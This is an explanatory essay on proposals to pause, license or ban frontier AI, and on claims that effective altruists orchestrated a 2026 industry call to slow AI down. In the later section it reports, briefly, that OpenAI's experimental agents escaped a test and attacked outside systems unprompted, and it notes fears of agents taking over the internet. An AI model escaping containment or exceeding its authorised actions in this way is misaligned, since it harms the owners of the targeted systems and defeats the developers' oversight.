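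A conditional slowdown would take effect only if a specified condition were met. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a treaty committing governments to pause if their AI safety institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable. Governments that disagree about the danger could all sign, since the sceptical ones would expect the condition never to be met. The difficulty would come in declaring that it had been met, because every government with a leading AI company would have a reason to delay.

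AI companies have made similar but weaker promises, called responsible scaling policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Holden Karnofsky spent part of 2023 persuading companies to adopt them, and people asked whether he favoured a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) first disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote, though he was less sure that a "partial pause" would be good. He thought there was more than a 10% risk that AI would transform the world within a few years, and that even decades might not be enough time to prepare.

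Karnofsky has also said that if everyone thought as he does, people would probably just pause and then demand a very strong safety case before continuing. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the common view that all the companies would like to slow down but don't trust their rivals to do the same. He thinks many companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so little would change if the cautious people withdrew. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so this conclusion is convenient for him, but it is consistent with what he wrote in 2023. "Wants to stop AI" accurately describes what he wishes for, but it is a poor description of what he has worked on.

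### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published eight days after GPT-4 came out, asked laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of models that would surpass GPT-4. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter also made most of the milder demands, including new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm.

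The letter was less sweeping than its reputation. The signatories said they did not want a pause "on AI development in general", and the Institute confirmed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could keep using products already on the market. Fortune (2023) listed Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the first 1,100 to sign. The total later reached 31,810. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months.

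The Future of Life Institute's second appeal, in October 2025, was shorter and stricter than its first. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the attempt. This is a ban because it has no set end, though it could be lifted. It would not apply to most AI, since the Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

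The people who signed it are too varied to belong to one movement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter adds the conservative host Glenn Beck, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. The Institute's pages give two totals for the number of signatures, 71,390 and 134,015, and even the lower one is far larger than any count of committed effective altruists.

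Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Institute, offered the statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, and none of them signed. In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he explains that the Institute deliberately left the terms loose because experts could work out the legal wording once there was the political will for a ban. That makes sense for a petition, but a working ban would have to stop development before it reached superintelligence, because a company may not know that a model is superintelligent until it has finished training it.

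### What MIRI and PauseAI would forbid

MIRI has drafted such a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and add that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would divide AI training into three tiers by the number of operations used.

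| Operations used in training | What the treaty would require |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Below $10^{22}$ | Nothing |

The treaty's upper limit of $10^{24}$ operations is a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would merely require a company to publish a report. A training run of that size would cost about $1.4 million, on the same assumptions about chips and prices that gave $140 million for $10^{26}$ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but no one could train another on that scale, possibly for decades.

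To enforce the limits, governments would track down AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, anywhere else. That limit would let a small business own useful hardware without being able to train a forbidden model before anybody noticed. Sixteen such chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take about 18 days to reach the monitored tier and about five years to reach the prohibited one.

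Better algorithms would undermine this, because they produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because ideas are harder to track than chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Ideas also seem to account for much of the progress now, since Kaplan has said that Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$ operations.

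MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting financial markets and creating "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think that risk would be lower than it is now. They accept that the political will doesn't exist. They also think that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Aaron Scher, the first author, was once less sure that delay would help. In September 2023 he contributed a post titled "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better" to an EA Forum debate.

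Yudkowsky used much harsher language in a March 2023 essay for Time, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban. The draft treaty relies mostly on sanctions, export controls and inspections, but it too would have the coalition disrupt forbidden projects "if needed".

PauseAI aims to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people have worked out how to continue it safely and under democratic control, according to its *Theory of Change*. It doesn't expect any company or country to stop alone, so it wants a treaty. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, so that threshold would cover almost every modern language model. A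 general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 could be built only if its safety "can be guaranteed".

### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The most detailed American proposal came from the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, which drafted a Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* is a hostile account of it from a libertarian magazine, but it is specific about the powers that a new federal agency would have had:

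- Developers would have needed a permit, and the agency could have stopped work on a permitted model that turned out to be too capable.
- The agency's administrator could have shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval.
- If the president had declared an AI emergency, the administrator could have seized or destroyed hardware and software and posted guards to keep people out.
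- Anyone who bought, sold or gave away a single high-performance chip without the right form would have committed a crime.

Open-source projects would have had to check every user's identity. Fines and fees would have funded the agency, and another clause would have made its rules easy to tighten but hard to loosen.

Some of this is less unusual than Reason suggests. American nuclear power stations need licences and pay fees to their regulator, and aviation officials can ground every aircraft of one model overnight. But those officials can't close an entire industry on suspicion. The administrator could have imposed the six-month pause that the 2023 letter called for without a vote in Congress, and "authoritarian" seems a fair word for that power, even if the danger is real.

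No member of Congress sponsored the bill. By May 2025 the centre had almost run out of money and was asking for donations on LessWrong, so the movement's large donors can't have been very eager to keep it going.

### Which of these groups belong to the movement?

None of these organisations presents itself as an effective altruist group, but all of them have some connection to the movement.

| Who | Strictest demand | Closest tie to effective altruism |
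|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published safety plans and outside checks | Early money from the movement's donors; the Amodeis reject the label |
| Alstott at RAND | Licences for advanced models | Open Philanthropy funded RAND |
| Karnofsky | A worldwide pause, if it were up to him | Co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Policy | Permits, with emergency power to shut down the industry | Its co-founder Thomas Larsen joined the EA Forum's debate on a pause |
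| PauseAI | A global halt until AI is safe | Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, has taken the 10% pledge |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | Tallinn helped to found it, but most of its money came from Buterin |
| MIRI | A treaty against large training runs, perhaps for decades | Past grants from Open Philanthropy; its founders are rationalists |

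Karnofsky has by far the best claim to be called an effective altruist, and he is the one who has worked for something much milder than he says he would prefer. Those at the strict end of the table mostly share the movement's fears and have taken some of its donors' money. According to Techdirt, Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that effective altruism's other causes mattered only because they brought people to "the actual plot".

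### What members think of a pause

In September 2023 Ben West of CEA organised a debate on the EA Forum about whether to push for a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander reports that everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would help. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts with readers' scores: 263 points for Elmore's case for taking the issue to the public, 141 for "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" by the researcher Nora Belrose, and 100 for an anonymous argument for conditional pauses. Readers also give points to good arguments they disagree with, so the scores are only a rough guide to opinion.

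A more direct measure came in August 2025, when Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked forum users to place themselves on a 21-point scale from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building human-level AI. The percentages are based on 39 votes.

| Position | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 10 | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 8 | 21% |
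| Other regulation | 12 | 31% |
| Neutral | 2 | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe American laboratory | 2 | 5% |

Fifteen of the 39 voters wanted to stop AI now or for good. If they had been a random sample of effective altruists, the true share could have been anywhere from about 23% to 54%, but they were volunteers, so the uncertainty is larger. A critic in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* pointed out that nobody from Open Philanthropy, CEA or 80,000 Hours seemed to have voted, and no large donors. The critic, who supports a pause, complains that most of the movement's money and influence supports racing to superintelligence "safely".

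Of 27 forum users who answered a second question, about 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company, and roughly half of those would accept a job making models more capable. So someone can want governments to stop the AI race and still think it acceptable to work for a company taking part in it.

A parallel vote on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, drew about 30 people from the rationalist community. A pause got the most support if it was global and almost none if one country had to do it alone. Voters strongly opposed never building AGI. Many critics miss the difference between wanting to delay AGI and wanting never to build it. A person who wants a ten-year delay may be looking forward to what comes after it.

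The much larger EA Survey doesn't show whether effective altruists want to stop or ban AI. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises the 2024 results on which causes deserve priority, but someone who puts AI first may want it banned, tested or merely studied.

There are signs that active support for a pause is becoming more respectable, though the example here is only one person's change of mind. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how an attendee left a PauseAI conference more favourable to the group, having found its lobbying and its commitment to nonviolence more reasonable than expected.

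### The case against delay

Matthew Barnett is the movement's best-known dissenter on this subject. Another effective altruist called him a traitor for co-founding an AI start-up, but he still considers himself an effective altruist. A day after Denkenberger's poll opened, Barnett noticed that he was the voter most favourable to acceleration so far, although he had chosen only "no regulations, no subsidy". He said he wanted this for now because existing AI was no more dangerous than smartphones. Once AI agents improved a lot, he would favour legal liability for harm and economic rights for AI systems, such as the right to own property. He expects that AI systems with these rights would have more to gain from trading with people than from overthrowing them.

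Barnett also puts a lot of weight on how AI could help people alive now, for instance by curing diseases. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues more broadly that pausing AI today resembles pausing electricity in 1880, because so much other progress would depend on AI.

Denkenberger offered a way to weigh delay against the other dangers that humanity faces while it waits. If those add a risk $b$ each year, then waiting $T$ years is worthwhile only if the risk from AI falls by more than that:

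$$r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{later}} > b \times T$$

In Denkenberger's example, risks other than AI total 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI is 10% if people build it now. A ten-year delay would then add one percentage point of other risk, so it would lower the total risk if safety research in that decade brought the AI risk below 9%.

The same calculation can include Barnett's concern. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.75% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The AI risk would then have to fall below about 8.25%. This changes the threshold only slightly, so the disagreement is mainly about the other quantities. Barnett thinks the risk is much lower, and one of the commenters doubted that a forced delay would gain much in practice.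 MIRI thinks the risk is far higher than 10% and that a decade might not be long enough.

### Grants to people who want a pause

Grants are stronger evidence of what effective altruists want than forum posts are. PauseAI US had three employees and a projected budget of about $440,000 for 2026. Even if Coefficient Giving had paid for all of it, that would have been about one eight-hundredth of the $351 million it committed to AI in 2025. A single $5.5 million grant to RAND in April 2023, for studying AI risk, was more than 12 times PauseAI US's budget.

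Most of the money goes to work that is little known outside the field. Olvera writes that narrow research makes up much of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, and describes colleagues who study computer chips, track cyberattacks or work out when models fail. Open Philanthropy did fund MIRI, and its largest grant was $7.7 million in 2020, but the funding was for technical research. MIRI changed its priorities only in 2024, when, Reason reports, it said it wanted to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

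The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, has been more willing to back MIRI since that change. Late in 2025 it promised to match the first $1.6 million of donations to the institute. This support is consistent with Tallinn's decision to sign the 2023 letter. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, now helps to pay for a campaign that would stop Anthropic's main work.

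These comparisons have two weaknesses. PauseAI is small and may not have been able to spend a large grant, so its budget is weak evidence of how much donors would give to a bigger campaign. Some technical work would also help to enforce a ban. A method for detecting what a distant data centre is doing could be as useful for enforcing MIRI's treaty as for enforcing export controls. Even allowing generously for both weaknesses, the movement's largest funder has not spent its money like an organisation whose main aim is to stop AI.

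### Do moderate rules lead to central control?

Adam Thierer thinks the mild proposals are dangerous too if they give officials authority over how AI develops. His R Street Institute paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), is mainly against state ownership. He argues that every major technology brings calls for the government to manage it centrally in the name of safety, security or jobs. The proposals for state control, he says, share the premise that AI is too important to leave to "competitive markets and decentralized experimentation". He predicts that officials would decide which firms deserved support and which uses were desirable, and that the trial and error that produces new ideas would stop. He accepts some rules, and prefers "generally applicable regulations", which treat AI like everything else.

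Licensing rests on a weaker form of the same premise, and a moderate rule could grow into central control in the following way. A regulator that tests models needs the power to block those that fail. To stop companies from training models in secret, it has to know where the chips are, so it asks for a register and then for inspectors. The Center for AI Policy's bill included most of these steps. Reason applies the argument to SB 1047, warning that the bill could be "similarly authoritarian" despite its milder language, because developers would have to prove in advance that a model could never cause critical harm.

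The usual reply is that a person who supports testing need not support a ban, any more than someone who wants crash tests wants to abolish cars. Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who do want a ban, treat licensing as a rival plan and reject it because regulators don't know how to make a superintelligence safe either. The reply is correct about what people believe, but it doesn't answer Thierer's worry about what happens to a power once the government has it. The officials who use it later may not share the intentions of those who asked for it.

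Events since 2023 mostly contradict the slippery-slope argument. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement after 15 months, and California and New York both enacted weaker laws than their legislatures first passed. The Center for AI Policy wanted rules that would be hard to loosen, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise its main threshold to cover fewer models, but never lower it to cover more. But three years is a short time, and a serious accident could quickly reverse the trend.

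Tegmark unintentionally gives the critics a better argument than the historical one. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he favours standards like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which he describes as a strict ban on medicines that haven't passed their trials. He expects such standards to permit useful AI but hold back superintelligence until somebody can show that it is safe. He says it is controversial whether anybody ever could. If nobody can, the standards would amount to a ban on superintelligence.

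Whether a testing rule stops AI therefore depends on who has to prove what. A careful company could expect to pass the FRONTIER Act's audits, but PauseAI wants a guarantee of safety before training begins, which no developer can give today.

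## Did effective altruists organise the 2026 call to slow AI down?

For years, most people who asked for a slowdown worked outside the leading AI companies, and the companies carried on regardless. Between July and September 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies, and then several chief executives, publicly supported being able to slow down. Some critics think the change was too sudden and well timed to be a coincidence, and believe effective altruists arranged it.

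### From the July incident to the September statements

On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that a large group of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test and broken into outside computer systems.

A week later, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

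The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals continue, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so a government could grant the whole request without ever using the tools.

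Some of them wanted more than that. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic early in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts had reached 100 million people by 10 September, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger said this about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading.

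Within days, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown himself, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the July incident, agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

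He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said this didn't mean halting the training of models. He thought the pause people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

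Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also spoke in favour of slowing down. On 14 September, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that major developers had backed Amodei's call and that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

### Who helped with the letter

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, published Wang's (2026) *INVESTIGATION* on 29 October. Wang describes "a premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and says they used the July incident, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over the AI safety debate.

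Wang's best evidence is about the letter, which had what Wang quotes as "organizational support" from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Wang then traces the careers, donors and political gifts of the people involved.

| Link | How well it holds up | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight and Encode helped with the letter | Well; the two groups' role is public | Open help with organising |
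| Page Hedley of Guidelight has used the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016 | Well; this is good evidence of a long involvement in the movement | Personal involvement |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which got $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund | Partly; Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, and FTX collapsed in 2022 | Past job |
| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Well, but the institute isn't one of the two groups that helped with the letter | Shared funding |
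| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | Badly; the founder speaks for a different movement | Past job |
| Adler gave money to a super PAC that gets most of its funds from Public First, which Anthropic supports | Well, as evidence that Adler and Anthropic favour similar candidates | Political donation |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Well; Encode names it as a donor | Shared funding |

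So at least one person with a long history in effective altruism helped to run a group that openly helped with the letter, and people who say the movement had nothing to do with the letter are wrong. But secret direction would require something like an instruction from a donor, a payment for signatures or a private plan that ties the letter to Coxon, and none of the links in the table is of that kind.

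The founder in the table, Jason Crawford, is a good test of how Wang uses the label. Crawford says on his website that he has spoken for the "progress movement", which studies how technology and industry have improved life and wants more of both. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a published conversation between Collier and Crawford, treats effective altruism and progress studies as two separate social movements with a good deal in common.

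Wang's mistake is understandable, though. In *AMA*, a question session on the EA Forum, Crawford (2020) listed four sources of funding, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn. He therefore counts as an effective altruist judging by who funded his work, though not by what he calls himself. Even if he were a devoted member of the movement, a job at his institute would be weak evidence of why Adler later helped with a letter.

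Encode's donors are also more varied than Wang's selection suggests. Encode names seven, including the Heising-Simons Foundation and Archewell, Prince Harry and Meghan's foundation. Two, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, belong to the circle that worries about extinction. The list doesn't show which donors give most, so those two could still matter more than the other five.

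Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives of frontier AI companies, which is its answer to the suspicion that AI companies control it. It does accept gifts from those companies' ordinary employees, who, it says, "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated". Some of the people who wanted such a letter may therefore already have been Encode's supporters, which would be a less sinister explanation of its role. OpenAI didn't treat Encode as an ally, and subpoenaed the group in 2025 during the company's legal fight with Musk.

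### Was the timing suspicious?

Gathering more than 1,100 signatures at rival companies within a week would have been very quick, so the organisers had probably started before 21 July. In that sense the effort was premeditated, as most open letters are. But an early start would count against the idea that they seized on the incident, and their statement doesn't mention the incident.

Wang also points to two bills that reached Congress on 23 July. Representative Ted Lieu presented one, the AI Kill Switch Act, as a response to the incident. The other, the FRONTIER Act, can't have begun as a response, because its sponsors had published a draft on 4 June. Wang adds that Anthropic ranks first among the contributors to Jay Obernolte's campaign and second among Lieu's. American companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, so these rankings add up gifts from a company's employees and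 its political action committee. The gifts may well buy attention, but they are ties to Anthropic, and counting them as ties to effective altruism assumes that the two are the same.

There is a more general weakness in this way of investigating. A few donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk for a decade, so most people with the experience to organise such a letter will have some connection to them. Suppose 80% do. If a group has two leaders, the chance that at least one of them has a tie is

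$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 96\%$$

An investigator would therefore nearly always find a link, whether or not anyone had directed the letter. Finding one helps readers take a shared outlook into account, but it barely helps them tell a conspiracy from a small field where people know each other.

The donors' main contribution may have been logistical. Employees of competing companies can't easily collect one another's signatures, so it helps to have an outside group check names and run a website. Without Guidelight and Encode, the letter might have come out later or attracted fewer signatures. But they could hardly have made OpenAI's chief scientist sign something he disagreed with.

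### Coxon's past

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, argued on 15 September that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work in the industry and then chose his moment to speak, with help from a network that knew how to use the media. News reports had presented Coxon as a young programmer who became frightened by what he was building.

Part of this correction is fair, because the early coverage was inaccurate even about where Coxon had worked. Fortune's headline gives the impression that he spent three years at Anthropic. According to Goertzel, Coxon says he spent those years at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He moved to Anthropic only in the summer of 2026, and reports of how long he stayed range from six weeks to four months.

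Goertzel gives two pieces of evidence that Coxon's fears came before his career in AI. The first is that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. This is weak evidence, since the grants a college receives don't show what its fellows think.

The other is a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, for people interested in the long-term future. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities. Goertzel himself calls it "online gossip", because records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The scholarship programme did exist. If Coxon received the money, he probably cared about the long-term future before he joined OpenAI, since he would otherwise have had little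 reason to apply.

It doesn't follow that anyone sent him there. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours has for years urged people to join AI companies and change them from within. But its current guide is wary of jobs that mainly make models more powerful, and pretraining is one of the clearest examples. If a network had wanted Coxon to be a whistleblower, he would probably also have spoken out sooner. He stayed at OpenAI during 2024, when other researchers were resigning and criticising the company.

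Coxon insisted that "this is not a marketing stunt", and Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. Coxon was also open about his plans, telling Time magazine that he admired the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and hoped to do public work "in that vein". He may well have timed his resignation carefully, but people who resign in protest usually do, and he could have done so without the help of a network.

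Coxon's past does affect how much his resignation should worry anyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher who already feared AI would quit in alarm 20% of the time if the companies were being reckless and 10% of the time if they weren't. The resignation would then double the odds that they were reckless. If the figures for a researcher with no earlier fears were 2% and 0.2%, the same resignation would multiply the odds by ten. The news reports encouraged readers to treat Coxon as a researcher with no earlier fears, though he probably had them.

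Hubinger's agreement should also be given less weight, because he worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. But he was criticising his own employer's readiness, and people don't often do that to please a donor. Past association is also an unreliable guide to what someone thinks now. Goertzel was once director of research at the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI, and he is now one of the doomers' more energetic critics.

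### The chief executives

It is even harder to see how effective altruists could have directed the company heads' statements. Two directors close to the movement had helped fire Altman in 2023. Musk and Altman had faced each other in court in April. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July letter, wrote that before Coxon said anything, Hassabis had supported the ability to slow down.

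A simpler explanation is that each of them would rather slow down if the others do too. Coxon's posts had made silence look bad, and once Amodei had published a plan, his rivals risked little by supporting it, since most of it depended on everybody joining. None of this requires a coordinator, though the companies could still be acting out of self-interest, for example by forming the cartel that Sacks suspected. Constantin reports that Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Such an agreement may be harder than it sounds, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged the problem when he wrote that some forms of coordination would need the government's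 support.

Effective altruists did influence these men in a looser sense. Amodei had moved in their circles for years, and Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom. Amodei's account of the July incident also cites an investigation by METR, which grew out of a research group founded by Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy. Critics can reasonably question whether METR exaggerates the danger, but OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident themselves, so the alarm didn't depend on METR alone.

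Amodei expected people to question his motives. He wrote that Anthropic had always informed the public about AI's risks, even when this "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

### Where the billion dollars comes from

The theory about 2026 builds on Sacks's broader claim that a $1 billion network had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Roytburg, Sacks thought Open Philanthropy's money had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.

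The figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who added up what a small group of donors had spent on efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk from AI. The total includes research as well as persuasion, and the recipients on Weiss-Blatt's map range from university laboratories to blogs. Roytburg adds that Open Philanthropy, by far the largest of the donors, paid for alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Grants for making chatbots follow instructions are hard to count as spending to turn people against them.

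Matthew Adelstein, the student blogger who defended the movement, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". The groups on the map use similar language, but people who read the same books often do. Weiss-Blatt has a good point that this isn't a grassroots movement, though, because many of these groups would be much smaller without a few very rich people.

The donors' $1 billion can be compared with industry lobbying, although the two totals measure different things. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, across every subject. If a tenth of the donors' money went on persuading the public and politicians, spread evenly over the decade since 2015, it came to $10 million a year, less than half of what Meta spent. But OpenAI reported spending less than $2 million on federal lobbying in 2024, so people worried about AI may for a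 time have outspent the companies building the most advanced models.

Both sides have since become much richer. Coefficient Giving's AI budget for a single year is now roughly what Sacks described as the size of the whole network. If it spent a tenth of that on persuasion, that would be $100 million, more than the $75 million or so that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised by June 2026. Sacks overstated how much of the old total was propaganda, but his worry about the donors' resources is more reasonable now than when he voiced it.

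### Did the money frighten the public?

If donors manufactured the fear of AI, it should have grown as they spent more. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Date of poll | More concerned than excited | What had happened since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
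| November 2021 | 37% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | FTX's charitable fund opened and collapsed; ChatGPT came out |
| August 2023 | 52% | ChatGPT spread; GPT-4 came out; the pause letter and the statement on extinction appeared |
| August 2024 | 51% | California's legislature debated SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 50% | Coefficient Giving was on its way to doubling its yearly spending on AI |

Nearly all of the increase came in the first eight months of 2023. Millions of people were then trying ChatGPT for the first time, but they were also reading about the pause letter, so Pew's figures can't show how much of the increase came from the product and how much from the warnings. Concern then stayed level for two years while the donors' spending rose steeply, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that their money produces fear.

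Pew's question covers every kind of worry, including jobs and cheating, while YouGov asked specifically about extinction. In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 43% in June 2025.

In the newest poll, by Politico and cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The result became public in September 2026, after the letter and Coxon's posts, and after the government had begun attacking effective altruism. That timing doesn't show that either campaign caused the concern, because a Reuters/Ipsos poll had already found in May 2023 that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but they suggest that a similar majority was worried about AI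 three years before anyone wrote *Pacing the Frontier*.

A defender of Sacks could reply that people normally get used to a new technology, so without the donors' money concern would have fallen after 2023 instead of staying level. National polls can't rule this out, because they can't show what people would have thought without the money. But a defender who argues this gives up the original claim, because keeping an existing fear alive is different from manufacturing it. The money may also have had most of its effect on a far smaller audience. A few dozen fellows in congressional offices could change a bill without affecting national polls.

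## Do effective altruists want governments to take over AI companies?

In June 2026 David Sacks warned that AI laboratories invite nationalisation when they say their work could end in catastrophe while racing ahead with it. Guillaume Verdon, a co-founder of effective accelerationism, replied that this was "their plan all along". Both think the warnings lead towards nationalisation, but Sacks accuses the laboratories of carelessness, which could provoke a takeover they don't want, while Verdon claims that the people giving the warnings want one. To show that, he would need a proposal, a private message, or at least some sign that they were pleased when officials tried to take charge.

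Sacks opposes state ownership himself. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his reaction to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public stakes in AI companies. Sacks also warned that government control of AI could bring a "CCP-style social credit system" to the United States, according to *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He still understood the plan's appeal, since the heads of the leading laboratories had repeatedly told people to expect mass job losses. But effective altruists are better known for warning about extinction than about unemployment.

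### Forms of government control

Nationalisation means taking AI companies or their frontier projects into government ownership or direct control, but people in this debate use the word for several arrangements that differ considerably in what they give the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, from "soft" versions such as minority stakes and profit-sharing partnerships.

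| Form | What the government gets | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Full or part ownership | A claim on profits and usually votes | The 10% federal stake in the chipmaker Intel |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions, with little or no claim on profits | U.S. Steel |
| Single national project | One effort under state direction, in place of competing companies | The Manhattan Project |
| International project | A laboratory that several governments run together | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
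| Emergency powers | Temporary command over what a company supplies, and to whom | Federal orders for ventilators in 2020 |
| Licensing | The right to refuse permission | Nuclear power stations |

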